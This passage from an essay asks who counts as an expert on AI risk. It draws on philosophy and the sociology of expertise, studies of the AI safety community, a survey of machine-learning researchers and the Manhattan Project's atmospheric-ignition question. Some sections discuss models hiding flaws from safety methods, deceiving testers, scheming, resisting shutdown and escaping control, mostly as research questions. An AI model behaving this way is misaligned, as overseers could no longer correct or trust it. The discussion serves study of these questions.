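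|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark question | Specifying how much computing a model may use on the test | Showing that past scores rose because test answers leaked into training data | Writing a harder benchmark when models near the top of the old one | After twelve months |
| Researcher question | Separating single research tasks from running a whole project | Showing that a forecast counts the same speedup twice | Testing AI on complete research projects | When it happens |
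| Catastrophe question | Separating extinction from lasting loss of control | Showing that an estimate treats connected risks as independent | Recording near misses in a consistent way | When one happens, or in 2100 |
| Safety-method question | Specifying which failures the method should prevent | Showing that a supposed guarantee rests on a false assumption | Planting known flaws in models to see whether the method finds them | When such systems exist |

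Better questions can advance research even when they don't help anyone predict when AI will reach a milestone. Grace and colleagues found a gap between forecasts of when AI would automate tasks and when it would automate occupations. The gap suggested that "when will AI overtake people?" is more than one question, though it didn't show when either would happen.

Ruling out an argument also doesn't settle the question it addresses. For example, Grace's correction of Armstrong and Sotala removed a reason for thinking that experts predict AI no differently from anyone else, but it didn't show that the experts were right. Similarly, refuting a well-known argument for catastrophe doesn't show that catastrophe is unlikely, because other arguments may be sound.

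Whether a safety method will work on more capable models is an unusual question because a negative answer may come early. If a method fails on today's models because they learn to hide what it looks for, it will probably fail on more capable models too. Success on today's models is much weaker evidence that a method will keep working. Researchers who break safety methods may therefore be making progress towards answers, while those who report successes are mostly adding to the evidence. Even a failure isn't conclusive, since a method that relies on a model's own abilities could improve as models do.

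Forecasters can check their predictions against measurements, such as METR's estimates of the length of tasks that AI can complete. But a measurement helps answer whether AI will outperform the best researchers only if what it measures has some connection with doing so.

On a strict reading, Croce's phrase "true answers" excludes much of this work. It does cover showing that an argument fails, because whether an argument works is often disputed, and "it doesn't" may be the true answer. But a new benchmark isn't an answer to a question, and people who pose a new question haven't yet answered it. The catastrophe question also fits the phrase badly, because its answer would be a probability.

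A looser reading seems closer to what Croce meant. In the definition, Croce writes only that experts *can* contribute by offering true answers, which leaves room for other kinds of contribution. The research virtues on Croce's list help people find new problems as well as solve old ones, and the list includes curiosity because it leads people to ask good questions. The later paper is more explicit, since its innovators may develop new resources and improve techniques, which would include building measurements.

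The looser reading, however, could make Gall an expert after all. A phrenologist could have designed more accurate callipers, asked sharper questions about particular bumps and refuted a rival's claims about them, all without making progress in understanding personality. Better questions and measurements should therefore count as progress only if they eventually help people reach true answers. For most questions about AI's future, nobody can yet confirm that they will.

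Researchers can sometimes partly check a claimed advance. They can check a test of AI research ability by seeing whether models that score higher also contribute more to finished projects. They can check a safety method by planting many kinds of flaws in today's models and seeing which ones it finds. No AI catastrophe has happened, so they have no known cases against which to check claims about one. Anyone who claims to have advanced the catastrophe question, other than by exposing a plain mistake, has to rely largely on other researchers agreeing.

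## Expertise as recognition by others and membership of a field

Reputational accounts of expertise hold that nobody is an expert without recognition by others. This makes recognition a requirement for expertise, whereas people usually treat the agreement of other researchers as evidence for a claim that nobody can check directly. In *Philosophical and Psychological Accounts of Expertise and Experts*, the philosopher Matt Stichter imagines someone loudly declaring that they are an expert, and says that others can always reply, "Only if we say you are".

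Goldman offered two counterexamples, much like Grundmann's unnoticed genius and successful charlatan. A newcomer to a town may be very good at helping people with some kind of problem before anyone there has heard of them, and a fraud may have a reputation for an ability they lack. So reputation is neither necessary nor sufficient for expertise.

Stichter can accept most of this. A complete beginner who spends ten years fishing alone on a desert island could become superb at it, and Stichter says this person may have expertise even though nobody knows. Other people confer only the status of an expert and the authority that comes with it. They can fail to give that status to someone who has expertise, such as the newcomer, or give it to someone who lacks expertise, such as the fraud. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether "expert" refers to the ability or the status.

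Stichter has a political reason for tying the word "expert" to status. People call someone an expert because they want something from that person, and they can stop listening if they no longer find it useful. Showing that you are skilled doesn't oblige anyone to defer to you. This is a fair point about authority, since even the world's best AI forecaster would have no right to set AI policy. But it doesn't require a reputational definition, because people can admit that someone knows more than they do and still decline to obey that person.

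Goldman also explained why people sometimes talk as if reputation were enough to make someone an expert. A historian might write that a king consulted his experts, meaning the court astrologers, without believing they could foresee anything. The historian is briefly adopting the king's point of view.

Watson points out in *Expertise and Society* that if reputation alone made people experts, rival groups could each create their own experts. People who fear an AI catastrophe and people who dismiss the idea each have authorities whom the other side doesn't recognise. Watson adds that recognition need not be arbitrary, because a group may call someone an expert for solving a widely recognised problem. This works well when people can see whether the problem has been solved, but they can't yet see whether anyone has correctly estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe.

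### Expertise as a network

The sociologist Gil Eyal focuses on what has to be in place for expertise to work rather than on who the experts are. In *From the Sociology of Intellectuals to the Sociology of Interventions*, Eyal and Buchholz (2010) describe research that treats expertise as a property of a network instead of a person or group. One of their examples comes from the philosopher Michel Foucault, who analysed how doctors came to see disease in a patient's body. Besides training, doctors needed instruments, medical concepts, authority from the state and suitably arranged hospitals.

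METR's assessment of Anthropic fits this description well. Without access to the company's data and staff, or to benchmarks that other people had built, the assessors would have known little more than other outsiders. On this account, the network of Kobe and the freelancers to whom he secretly passes his translation work can translate Swahili, even though Kobe himself can't.

It is hard to say what the network has to achieve. Eyal and Buchholz write of a network that makes a statement "hold up, circulate, and produce effects", but a false statement can do all of these for a long time. A well-connected network could succeed in producing an estimate of AI risk that governments will act on, even if the estimate is terrible. If the network's task is to produce an accurate estimate, somebody still has to check whether it is accurate. The network account is therefore better at explaining where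 expertise comes from than at showing that it exists.

Eyal's related idea of "spaces between fields" concerns where such networks form. A field, in the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's sense, is a fairly self-governing area of activity, such as academic physics, whose members compete for each other's recognition. The areas between fields have blurred boundaries. On Think Tanks, a website about policy research organisations, gives the example of think tanks, which the sociologist Thomas Medvetz described as juggling academic credentials, political power, media presence and money. A think tank's staff may be partly researchers and partly lobbyists, so it is unclear whose recognition would make them experts.

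*Disciplining an Unruly Field*, a study of terrorism experts, reports that they often describe their own field as failing. It argues that terrorism research was never a bounded discipline, and that researchers complain of failure partly to make it one. So a subject can lack clear boundaries without having failed, but that doesn't show that anyone in it is competent.

### What studies of AI safety have found

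Sociologists have applied Eyal's idea to AI safety. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper for a sociology conference in August 2026, asks directly what AI safety expertise is. It combines three studies:

- An analysis of technical experiments, which looks at how researchers make speculative risks from rogue AI tangible. They do so, for example, by putting a model under stress or by showing that a bad behaviour can occur at all.
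- A map of who collaborates with whom, in which people with mixed credentials connect universities to companies.
- A reading of job advertisements, to see how organisations describe the people they want when the work itself is poorly defined.

The paper concludes that AI safety is a space between universities, AI companies, non-profits and governments, and that its ambiguities are productive rather than signs of immaturity or deception. This plausibly describes how the work gets done, since someone who knows both a company's models and academic methods can do experiments that neither side could do alone. But ambiguity that helps people collaborate may not help them find out what is true.

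Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, reached a more critical conclusion. They asked how the AI safety community develops and maintains itself, treating it as an "epistemic community", meaning one with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They examined four sites where this happens:

1. Web forums and career advice
2. AI forecasting
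3. AI safety research
4. Prize competitions

Ahmed and colleagues argue that these activities reinforce each other. They imagine a computer science student who joins a club, reads *Superintelligence* and the forums, chooses a career on that basis and takes a job building language models, while still reading safety research on the same forums. The student's moral convictions and factual beliefs about AI come from the same source. Ahmed and colleagues think anyone evaluating the community's claims needs to understand how its culture combines them, especially now that its members work in companies, universities and policy organisations.

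Ahmed and colleagues describe one community in depth and deliberately leave parallel ones aside, so they can't show that AI safety is unusual. Shared values are part of what political scientists mean by an epistemic community. Eyal and Buchholz report that such communities differ from professions partly because they are small and their members share principles. Ahmed and colleagues' study gives good reason to examine the community's claims carefully, but no reason to think any particular claim is false.

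The Transformer article *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes AI safety as a field with its own training programmes, funders and places to publish. To join the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI behave as intended, people have to earn "significant trust" from existing members, and working in the field professionally isn't enough. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million to groups working on transformative AI since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder, so the publication had a reason to be gentle, which makes the article's criticism somewhat more credible.

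According to Transformer, researchers avoid conventional publishing partly because even a fast conference takes about three months, which is a long time in AI. They get quicker and often more detailed discussion on their own forums, but fewer strangers examine their work. Some specialists in language processing complain, for instance, that newcomers studying the inner workings of models keep reinventing existing methods.

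Co-authorship is one measure of how separate AI safety is from its nearest neighbour, AI ethics, which concentrates on present harms such as bias. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They linked authors who had written papers together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. About 83% of collaborations were between two safety authors or two ethics authors. A chain of five or fewer co-author links connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random.

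The division is real but probably less sharp than the 83% figure suggests. Roytburg and Miller say that figure covers authors who work exclusively on one side, yet 51% of the authors with at least two papers had matched keywords from both. They also stress that a few people connect the two groups, because the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the groups. But the figure was 86.4% with shuffled labels, so it mostly reflects how a few prolific authors dominate any such network. The study also leaves out preprints and forum posts, where the most insular work would appear. Two specialised fields can also be separate without either being incompetent, as chemistry and geology presumably are.

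How a field is defined affects who gets called an expert in it. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that AI safety should include all research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. Many researchers would accept this definition if asked, but they often reserve the term for work on future catastrophes. Under the broader definition, someone who studies discrimination by hiring software is an AI safety researcher, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini want such people included in political discussions of safety.

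Adopting their definition would give many people a new status without teaching them anything. A specialist in biased hiring software, for example, would know no more about the probability of a catastrophe than before. But a field's boundaries also influence what researchers read and whom they work with, so a change in status could eventually change what they know.

### Communities that certify their own members

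The AI safety community only partly certifies its own members. The papers that Roytburg and Miller counted had passed through conferences, most of them general ones, and *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, an analysis of the field's funding and research, found that government money overtook philanthropy in around 2023. Critics could argue that members lack expertise because their own community certifies them, but that wouldn't follow even if nobody else did.

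Astrologers, for example, run schools, set exams and award each other diplomas. In a test that the physicist Shawn Carlson published in 1985, astrologers tried to pick which of three personality profiles belonged to the person with a given birth chart, and did about as well as chance. So an astrology diploma is evidence that someone knows astrology, but not that they know anything about personality.

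Early climate science was similar. In the 1960s only a few groups were building computer models of the climate, and the people best able to judge the work were mostly those doing it. In 1967 two of these researchers, Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald, calculated that more carbon dioxide would warm the lower atmosphere but cool the stratosphere above it. Later measurements found both changes. A brighter sun would have warmed both layers, so the measurements favoured carbon dioxide over the sun as the explanation.

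Almost any new specialism has to certify its own members, because nobody else understands the work. Suppose that 90% of genuine specialisms do this in their early years, and that all sham ones do. Learning that a specialism certifies its own members then multiplies the odds that it is a sham by only 1/0.9, or about 1.1.

Self-certification weakens the evidence provided by agreement among a community's members. If a community admits people partly because they find its arguments convincing, their later agreement gives outsiders very little evidence that those arguments are right. A hundred members who think AI is dangerous may provide hardly more evidence than ten if people who disagreed were less likely to join. The same is true of a group that admits only sceptics.

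Recognition from a wider circle doesn't solve the problem. Governments can nominate people to a panel simply because the community already respects them. Established disciplines can go wrong too. *Credibility in Social and Personality Psychology* argues that psychologists' conventional criteria for expertise have made them resist direct replication, where other researchers repeat an experiment to check its result. Peer review would bring AI safety research more criticism, but reviewers can share a field's mistakes.

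### Outside checks on AI safety

Astrology and climate science differ in how they did on a test whose result didn't depend on what their members thought. Such a test is most informative when the community's claims predict something that its critics don't expect. AI safety has checks of this kind for some questions:

| | Is there an outside check? | What does it leave open? |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark question | Yes, the score | Very little, but it tests skill at forecasting, not at safety research |
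| Researcher question | In part, through measurements of what AI can do | What those measurements imply about the date |
| Catastrophe question | Only for some of the claims behind an estimate | The probability itself |
| Safety-method question | Yes for today's models, since outsiders can try to defeat the method | Whether it works on systems more capable than people |

Experiments on today's models provide some check on the claims behind estimates of catastrophe, such as the claim that models will deceive the people testing them. Outsiders can repeat an experiment to see whether the model behaves the same way, but it is harder to tell whether that behaviour amounts to scheming. Transformer quotes researchers who fear that studies of scheming could repeat the errors of the people who tried to teach apes language in the 1970s. The papers come mostly from a small group of overlapping authors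 who already expect powerful AI soon and may read too much into what they see.

The history of ape research also suggests a remedy. The psychologist Herbert Terrace led a project to teach sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim, and at first believed that Nim was making sentences. When Terrace studied the videotapes, he found that Nim was largely copying his teachers. Terrace was an insider, but the tapes recorded what Nim did regardless of what anyone hoped to see. Safety researchers could similarly publish full records of a model's behaviour, state beforehand what would count as scheming, and have people who don't know the hypothesis classify the results.

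Even a perfect record on such experiments would leave the probability of catastrophe uncertain, because that probability also depends on how people respond and on what future systems are like. Outsiders could check an important part of the theory behind early climate models decades before the warming became obvious, because physicists had already measured in the laboratory how carbon dioxide absorbs heat. Nobody has comparable measurements of how an AI system more capable than people would behave.

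## Contributory, interactional, referred and meta-expertise

Immersion accounts of expertise also start from communities of specialists, but they base expertise on what people absorb there rather than on whether anyone recognises them. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans developed the best-known account of this kind. Sociologists had spent thirty years showing that scientists settle disputes partly through trust, reputation and politics. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans (2002) asked why anyone should give scientists' advice special weight if scientists have no special access to the truth. They answered that scientists have relevant experience that other people lack.

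After fallout from the Chernobyl disaster contaminated the hills of Cumbria, the sociologist Brian Wynne found that local sheep farmers knew a great deal about how sheep and rainwater behave there, but government scientists were reluctant to take their advice. Collins and Evans call the farmers experts because of their experience, even without formal credentials. By the same reasoning, they hold that scientists have no special authority on technical questions outside their own specialism.

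Much of what people gain from experience is tacit knowledge, which they haven't put into words. *Bringing tacit knowledge back to contributory and interactional expertise* (Reyes-Galindo and Duarte, 2015) describes three types that Collins distinguished. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could write down but haven't, such as the trick that solves a textbook problem. Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, like the ability to ride a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and people can acquire it only by taking part in the group's life. It includes a sense of which problems matter and which papers are out of date.

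### From beer mats to contributory expertise

In their 2007 book *Rethinking Expertise*, Collins and Evans arranged knowledge of a specialism as a kind of ladder. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of reading notes on the book, gives these rungs:

- Beer-mat knowledge is an isolated fact, such as the rule for moving a bishop, which doesn't make anyone a chess player.
- Popular understanding is a deeper grasp of what the ideas mean, but it is adequate only for settled science.
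- Primary-source knowledge comes from reading the specialists' own literature, perhaps without knowing what they consider important.
- Interactional expertise is fluency in the specialists' language without the ability to do their work.
- Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work and add to it.

People who know a field only through its papers can miss which ones its experts take seriously, as an episode from Collins's long study of gravitational-wave physicists shows. In 1996 Joseph Weber, a pioneer of the field, published a paper reporting new evidence for his claimed detections, which other physicists had come to reject. In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins (2016) recalls asking physicists about the paper and discovering that he was the only person who had read it. They ignored it because Weber's reputation had fallen so low, but to an outsider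 it looked like it could win a Nobel prize.

The idea that someone can master the language of a practice without taking part in it grew out of an argument about AI. Hubert Dreyfus, co-author of the five-stage model of skill, held that computers couldn't be intelligent without bodies. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat replied with the case of Madeleine, a woman almost totally disabled from birth who spoke fluently. Collins concluded that our way of talking about chairs can only arise in a society where people sit in them, but that an individual can learn to talk that way without ever sitting in one.

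Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, call the boldest form of this claim the "strong interactional hypothesis". It holds that, in principle, someone with only interactional expertise can become so fluent that no test using language alone could distinguish them from someone who does the work. They didn't really believe the hypothesis when they began testing it, and were surprised not to find a point at which it failed.

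### Imitation games

Their test is a version of the parlour game that inspired Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. A judge who belongs to a group questions another member and someone pretending to be one, and tries to tell which is which. Blind people pretending to be sighted do much better at this than sighted people pretending to be blind. Blind people spend their lives hearing sighted people talk, whereas most sighted people have little contact with blind people's conversation. Both groups face the same kind of task, so the comparison is good evidence that immersion is important.

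Collins took the test himself after about ten years among gravitational-wave physicists, although he couldn't do their calculations or help build their equipment. One physicist set seven technical questions, and Collins and another physicist answered them. Nine more physicists read both sets of answers, knowing that one was by Collins. Seven couldn't tell which, and two thought Collins was the physicist. The organisers had banned mathematical questions and edited out obvious differences of style, so the result shows only that Collins could discuss the physics.

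By 2015 Collins was going to only about one physics meeting a year, and he arranged a larger game to see how much he had forgotten. The eight new questions included whether a laser ten times as powerful would make a detector more sensitive. Nine people answered: Collins, three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers or astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew Collins's work. Markers scored the 72 answers in random order from 1 to 4, which gives each person a total between 8 and 32. The average totals were:

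| Who answered | Marked by gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by social scientists new to the subject | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 17 | 13 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 | 28 |

The astronomers and astrophysicists did little better than the social scientists, even though they worked alongside the specialists. One of them had relied on seminars, popular articles and papers read for committees. With so few people, the small differences in the table mean little, but the gap between Collins and the non-specialist physicists is large. Social scientists new to the subject gave everyone 17 to 20 marks, close to the midpoint of the scale, so they evidently couldn't tell who knew the subject.

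The game also showed how fluency goes out of date. Collins gave the physicists low marks for their answers about why one might build a detector underground because he thought the main reason was to escape disturbances from the wind. That had been the accepted view ten years earlier, but specialists had since decided that tiny ripples in the ground mattered more. AI changes much faster than gravitational-wave physics did, so someone who left a leading AI company two years ago could already be making similar mistakes without noticing.

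### Referred expertise and meta-expertise

The manager of a large scientific project can't do every specialist's work, but a manager who has done research in a related science knows what it takes to make a contribution, unlike a visiting sociologist. Collins and Evans call this referred expertise, by analogy with the pain a back injury can cause in a leg. *Trading Zones Revisited* (2017) gives the example of astrophysicists who joined the gravitational-wave community. They brought their old expertise, but fitted in by learning the new field's language.

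In *Expertise revisited II*, Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016) later divided referred expertise into two kinds. The first is technical knowledge from one field applied in another, which succeeds only if the person becomes fluent in the new field. The second is skill at judging specialists, some of which carries over between fields. Without fluency, an outsider may be more confident than the specialists, because simplified accounts of a science leave out most of the arguments against its conclusions.

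The ability to judge who is an expert, and how good their expertise is, is meta-expertise. Collins and Evans describe several kinds, which they usually call "discrimination":

- Most members of a society can tell astronomers from astrologers. Many also know that scientists have rejected cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion can happen at room temperature, though the claim's co-founder knows far more physics than they do.
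- People with local experience can judge particular institutions. The Cumbrian farmers had learned to doubt statements from the nearby nuclear plant.
- Specialists know which of their colleagues to take seriously, which is how they knew to ignore Weber's paper.
- Sociologists of science can sometimes recognise a false controversy, in which a dispute looks open to outsiders although specialists have settled it.

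The public can reject cold fusion because people hear about the scientific consensus against it. This ability is much less useful for judging the probability of an AI catastrophe, on which there is no consensus. Specialists' knowledge of their colleagues is hard to replace. When physicists first detected a gravitational wave in 2015, Collins saved emails about it from 45 people and had some idea who 20 of them were. A few years earlier, that number would have been about 40. Learning whom to believe takes years, whereas he could catch up on the physics in a short conversation.

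### Criticisms of the scheme

In *Clarifying interactional and contributory expertise*, Goddiksen finds the distinction fruitful but vague and inconsistent. According to Reyes-Galindo and Duarte, who find the idea promising, Goddiksen proposes that contributory experts are people whose contributions would entitle them to authorship of scientific papers. Technicians who prepare samples in climate-history laboratories don't need to know the theory and don't become authors, while people who interpret the data do. However, managers of large projects can also become authors, and their expertise may be mostly interactional.

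Goddiksen also argues that passing an imitation game differs from being able to work with specialists, because people can collaborate while attaching different meanings to the same things. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte agree that such collaboration happens, but reserve "interactional expertise" for people who share the specialists' meanings.

The more important dispute is over whether people could acquire basic interactional expertise by reading alone. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte reply that collective tacit knowledge requires immersion. This is convincing for a field whose members discuss each other's reliability in person, but less clearly so for AI safety, where researchers argue publicly on web forums and a patient reader can see which posts they ignore. But Collins found even emails hard to interpret when he didn't know the sender, so a forum reader probably misses something too.

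In *A Pluralistic Approach to Interactional Expertise*, Plaisance and Kennedy (2014) raise a different objection to the imitation game, which is that it favours outsiders who sound like the specialists, when an outsider's value may lie in seeing things differently. They would return to the 2002 definition, under which an interactional expert knows enough to "interact interestingly" with specialists.

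Collins and Evans reply that they never made passing the game a requirement, and that a broad definition would let in too many people. Their example is parents who believed that the MMR vaccine had caused their child's autism. The parents had strong views and much at stake, but lacked the technical understanding to judge the cause. Collins and Evans would ask how long someone has spent talking with the specialists, and whether they can tell which publications are credible without having it explained to them.

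Plaisance and Kennedy are right that specialists can overlook useful knowledge, but we can take that knowledge into account without broadening the definition of interactional expertise. A teacher who has watched AI change how pupils work may know something that AI researchers don't. Like the sheep farmers, the teacher has contributory expertise in another subject, and is worth listening to even if they can't talk like an AI researcher.

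A reviewer of *Rethinking Expertise* in American Scientist (2008) argued that the book's scheme works when one specialty is clearly relevant, but not when many compete. In lawsuits over whether the morning-sickness drug Bendectin caused birth defects, American judges had to decide whether to hear from epidemiologists, structural chemists, people who experiment on animals, or people who combine the results of earlier studies. A judge fluent in one of these subjects wouldn't have known from that how much the others mattered. The reviewer also asked who counts as contributing to a discovery, since technicians, lawyers and critics may all have helped.

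Collins and colleagues partly answer this with what they call technical formulation, the task of deciding which kinds of expertise a technical question needs. In Cumbria, the farmers were essential if the question was how to farm sheep on radioactive pasture, but had little to add if it was how long radioactive isotopes last in soil. Collins and colleagues want specialists and well-informed social scientists to make this decision together, but they recognise that someone must first choose the specialists. For the catastrophe question, machine-learning researchers might formulate the problem as whether an AI system could escape human control, while political scientists might formulate it as whether governments would act in time. The scheme gives no independent way to choose between these formulations.

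### The participants in debates about AI risk

The scheme is more useful for seeing what each participant in these debates is an expert in. Individuals vary, and many belong to more than one group, but a typical classification would be:

| Group | Contributory expertise | What they may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers who train models | Building today's systems | Familiarity with the arguments about risk |
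| Alignment researchers, who try to make AI behave as intended | Testing and changing the behaviour of today's models | Experience of training the largest models, and knowledge of politics |
| Philosophers | Analysing arguments | Practical experience of machine learning |
| Policy analysts | Designing rules and institutions | Practical experience of machine learning |
| Eminent scientists from other fields | Their own science | Fluency in both machine learning and the arguments about risk |
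| Journalists | Finding things out and explaining them | Practical experience, and sometimes fluency |
| Generalist forecasters | Short-range forecasting | Fluency in machine learning |

Philosophers are hard to place in these categories. A philosopher who talks easily with engineers has interactional expertise in machine learning. But much of the work on AI risk consists of making and criticising arguments, and a philosopher who finds a mistake in an argument has contributed to that work. Collins and colleagues admit that they can't draw the line between interactional and contributory expertise in subjects like literary criticism, where there is no practical work separate from the talk. Parts of the AI risk debate are like this, so someone could be a contributory expert in the debate without having trained a model.

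Policy analysts and journalists may both be fluent, but that doesn't make their judgements equally good. Selinger and Mix (2004), in *On interactional expertise*, complained that Collins's category treated activists, sociologists, critics, journalists and some science administrators as equivalent sources of knowledge. The later acceptance that fluency comes in degrees partly meets this objection. A journalist who has covered AI companies for ten years may know which researchers are trusted by their peers, while one who has just taken up the subject may have only a popular understanding, which is not enough for a disputed subject like AI risk.

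Eminent scientists from other fields are the most likely to receive more deference than their expertise justifies. They know how research works and may notice a badly designed experiment. But the astronomers and astrophysicists in Collins's second game did poorly, even though they worked in a neighbouring field. The knowledge of scientists who are eminent in the right field can also go out of date. Collins and Evans cite the biologist Peter Duesberg and the Nobel laureate Kary Mullis, whose views on AIDS contributed to the South African government's decision not to give antiretroviral drugs to pregnant women.

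Generalist forecasters raise a problem for the whole approach. Few superforecasters have spent years talking with AI researchers. They still matched the experts overall in the 2022 tournament, though not on the AI questions, where fluency in the field may have helped the experts. People can evidently forecast a subject well without belonging to its community, which suggests that immersion and reliability are different kinds of expertise.

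### What machine-learning experts know about AI safety

Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, provides some evidence on whether people who build AI are fluent in the risk debate. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. They rated their familiarity with eight terms. The table shows the share who had never heard of a term or had only heard of it:

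| Term | Meaning | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways of supervising AI as it becomes more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as staying in operation | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | The proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed | 77% |
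| Machine learning algorithms | Methods by which computers learn from data | 0% |
| Logistic regression | A basic method for estimating the probability of an outcome | 2% |
| Empirical risk minimization | Choosing a model by its average error on training data | 43% |
| Markov random fields | A way of representing how variables depend on each other | 41% |

Contributory expertise in machine learning need not bring fluency in AI safety, and the safety researchers were less familiar with the harder machine-learning terms. The contrast is less stark, though, because over 40% of respondents were unfamiliar with two of the machine-learning terms, so not knowing a specialised term is common even among people in the field. People can also hold an idea without knowing its name. About half of the respondents agreed that advanced AI systems will develop drives to preserve themselves, though most didn't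 know the term "instrumental convergence".

Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41% of the others. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated weakly and negatively (−0.23) with agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, and accounted for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so those who didn't know the terms didn't usually dismiss the danger.

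Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. Respondents also read a short passage, usually about the dangers of advanced technology, which changed their views little if at all. This doesn't refute Field's suggestion, because a few minutes of reading can't make someone fluent in the research. Only about a tenth of the people Field emailed took part, which is a more serious weakness because those interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. Most of the safety researchers also came from a single fellowship programme.

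Recognising a term falls far short of interactional expertise. An imitation game would be a better test. Safety researchers could set questions about AI risk, engineers and other safety researchers could answer them, and judges could try to tell which answers came from engineers. Engineers could then set questions about training models, to see how well safety researchers understand that work.

### Fluency when nobody yet does the work

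Such a game would show whether someone could talk like a safety researcher, but not whether safety researchers know what they are talking about when the subject is superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Collins and Evans call interactional expertise "parasitical", because a language decays or becomes distorted unless its speakers stay in contact with people who do the work. Someone can learn to talk about tennis without playing, but only because other people play. Nobody has yet built or supervised a superintelligence, so there are no practitioners to learn the language from.

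One possible answer is that people who are fluent have learned the language of today's machine learning, which is a real practice. People who talk regularly with engineers can learn how models fail, which tests are misleading and which companies' claims to doubt. This knowledge helps with the benchmark question. It helps with questions about superintelligence only to the extent that superintelligence resembles today's models, and talking with today's engineers can't establish how close the resemblance is.

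Or they may be fluent in the debate itself. People who have argued about superintelligence for years know the standard positions, the replies to them and which arguments their colleagues have abandoned. A newcomer needs a long time to learn this. A good imitation game would expose someone bluffing, but it would also expose someone pretending to be an astrologer. Collins and Evans accept that drawing up astrological charts takes skill, but they exclude astrologers from technical decisions because of what astrology claims. They admit they can say very little about how to choose between fields.

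Their reluctance follows from their method. In *Are experts right or are they members of expert groups*, Collins explains why scientists believe what they do without appealing to what is true. That is reasonable for a sociologist, but the account then gives no way to distinguish a community that understands its subject from one that has only learned to discuss it.

One test Collins and Evans suggest is whether a group's expertise is continuous with that of the scientists working directly on the question. The sheep farmers' knowledge passes because it was continuous with radiation ecology, while astrology fails. AI safety does fairly well, because many alignment researchers experiment on the same kinds of model that engineers build. This continuity supports their claim to expertise about those models, but not about superintelligence, which has no established group of practitioners with whom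 anyone's expertise could be continuous.

Collins passed his first imitation game in gravitational-wave physics about ten years before anyone detected a gravitational wave, so a community can have a rich language, and outsiders can learn it, before the community finds what it is looking for. This may seem a more hopeful precedent, but the physicists were already building and running detectors, and they corrected what they said through this work. For instance, they changed their minds about underground detectors after finding that the effect of the wind was small. Weber had also built detectors and was still wrong about having found the waves. Other people could build detectors too, which eventually counted against him.

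Alignment researchers can test some of their ideas but not others. Scalable oversight is already partly a practice, since researchers can try out supervision methods on planted errors. They can test instrumental convergence on today's models by seeing whether a model resists being shut down before it finishes a task, though a model that doesn't resist may just be too weak to infer that resisting would help. They can test almost nothing about coherent extrapolated volition, because nobody can find out what a wiser humanity would want and compare it with what a machine does. People can learn to discuss it with complete fluency, but if they are mistaken, they are likely to find out only through someone else's argument.

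## Whether there can be expertise about technology that has not been built

The lack of anyone who works with superhuman AI limits more than fluency. A sceptic can use it to argue that nobody is an expert on such systems at all:

1. Expertise about a kind of thing requires dealings with things of that kind, such as building, testing or observing them.
2. No AI system that is more capable than people in general exists yet, and neither does anything else of the same kind.
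3. So nobody is an expert on such systems.

The sceptic claims that nobody has had any way to become an expert, which is a stronger claim than that nobody can check long-range forecasts. A forecaster whom nobody can check might still be reliable, like BonJour's clairvoyant. The sceptic's conclusion follows from the premises, so the argument is sound if they are true.

### Whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere

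Physicists had to judge the dangers of the atomic bomb before one existed. In the summer of 1942, three years before the first bomb exploded, a group met at Berkeley to discuss its design. Edward Teller pointed out that the explosion would produce temperatures never before reached on earth, which might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each fusion released enough energy to set off others, the reaction could spread around the world. J. Robert Oppenheimer took the idea seriously enough to travel to discuss it with his superior, Arthur Compton.

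Nobody had seen a nuclear explosion, or even measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, describe how the physicists managed without this. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, estimated that the chance of a chain reaction was very low. In 1946, a year after the first test, Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out a fuller argument in a secret report:

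1. The reaction can spread only if fusion releases energy faster than the hot air loses it.
2. To exaggerate the gain, assume that nitrogen nuclei fuse every time they collide with enough energy to overcome their electrical repulsion, and that each fusion releases 17.7 million electronvolts, about the most it could.
3. The air loses energy because its hot electrons give off X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them.
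4. At every temperature, the loss is greater than the gain. The margin is narrowest at over 100 billion degrees, where the loss is still about 1.6 times the gain.

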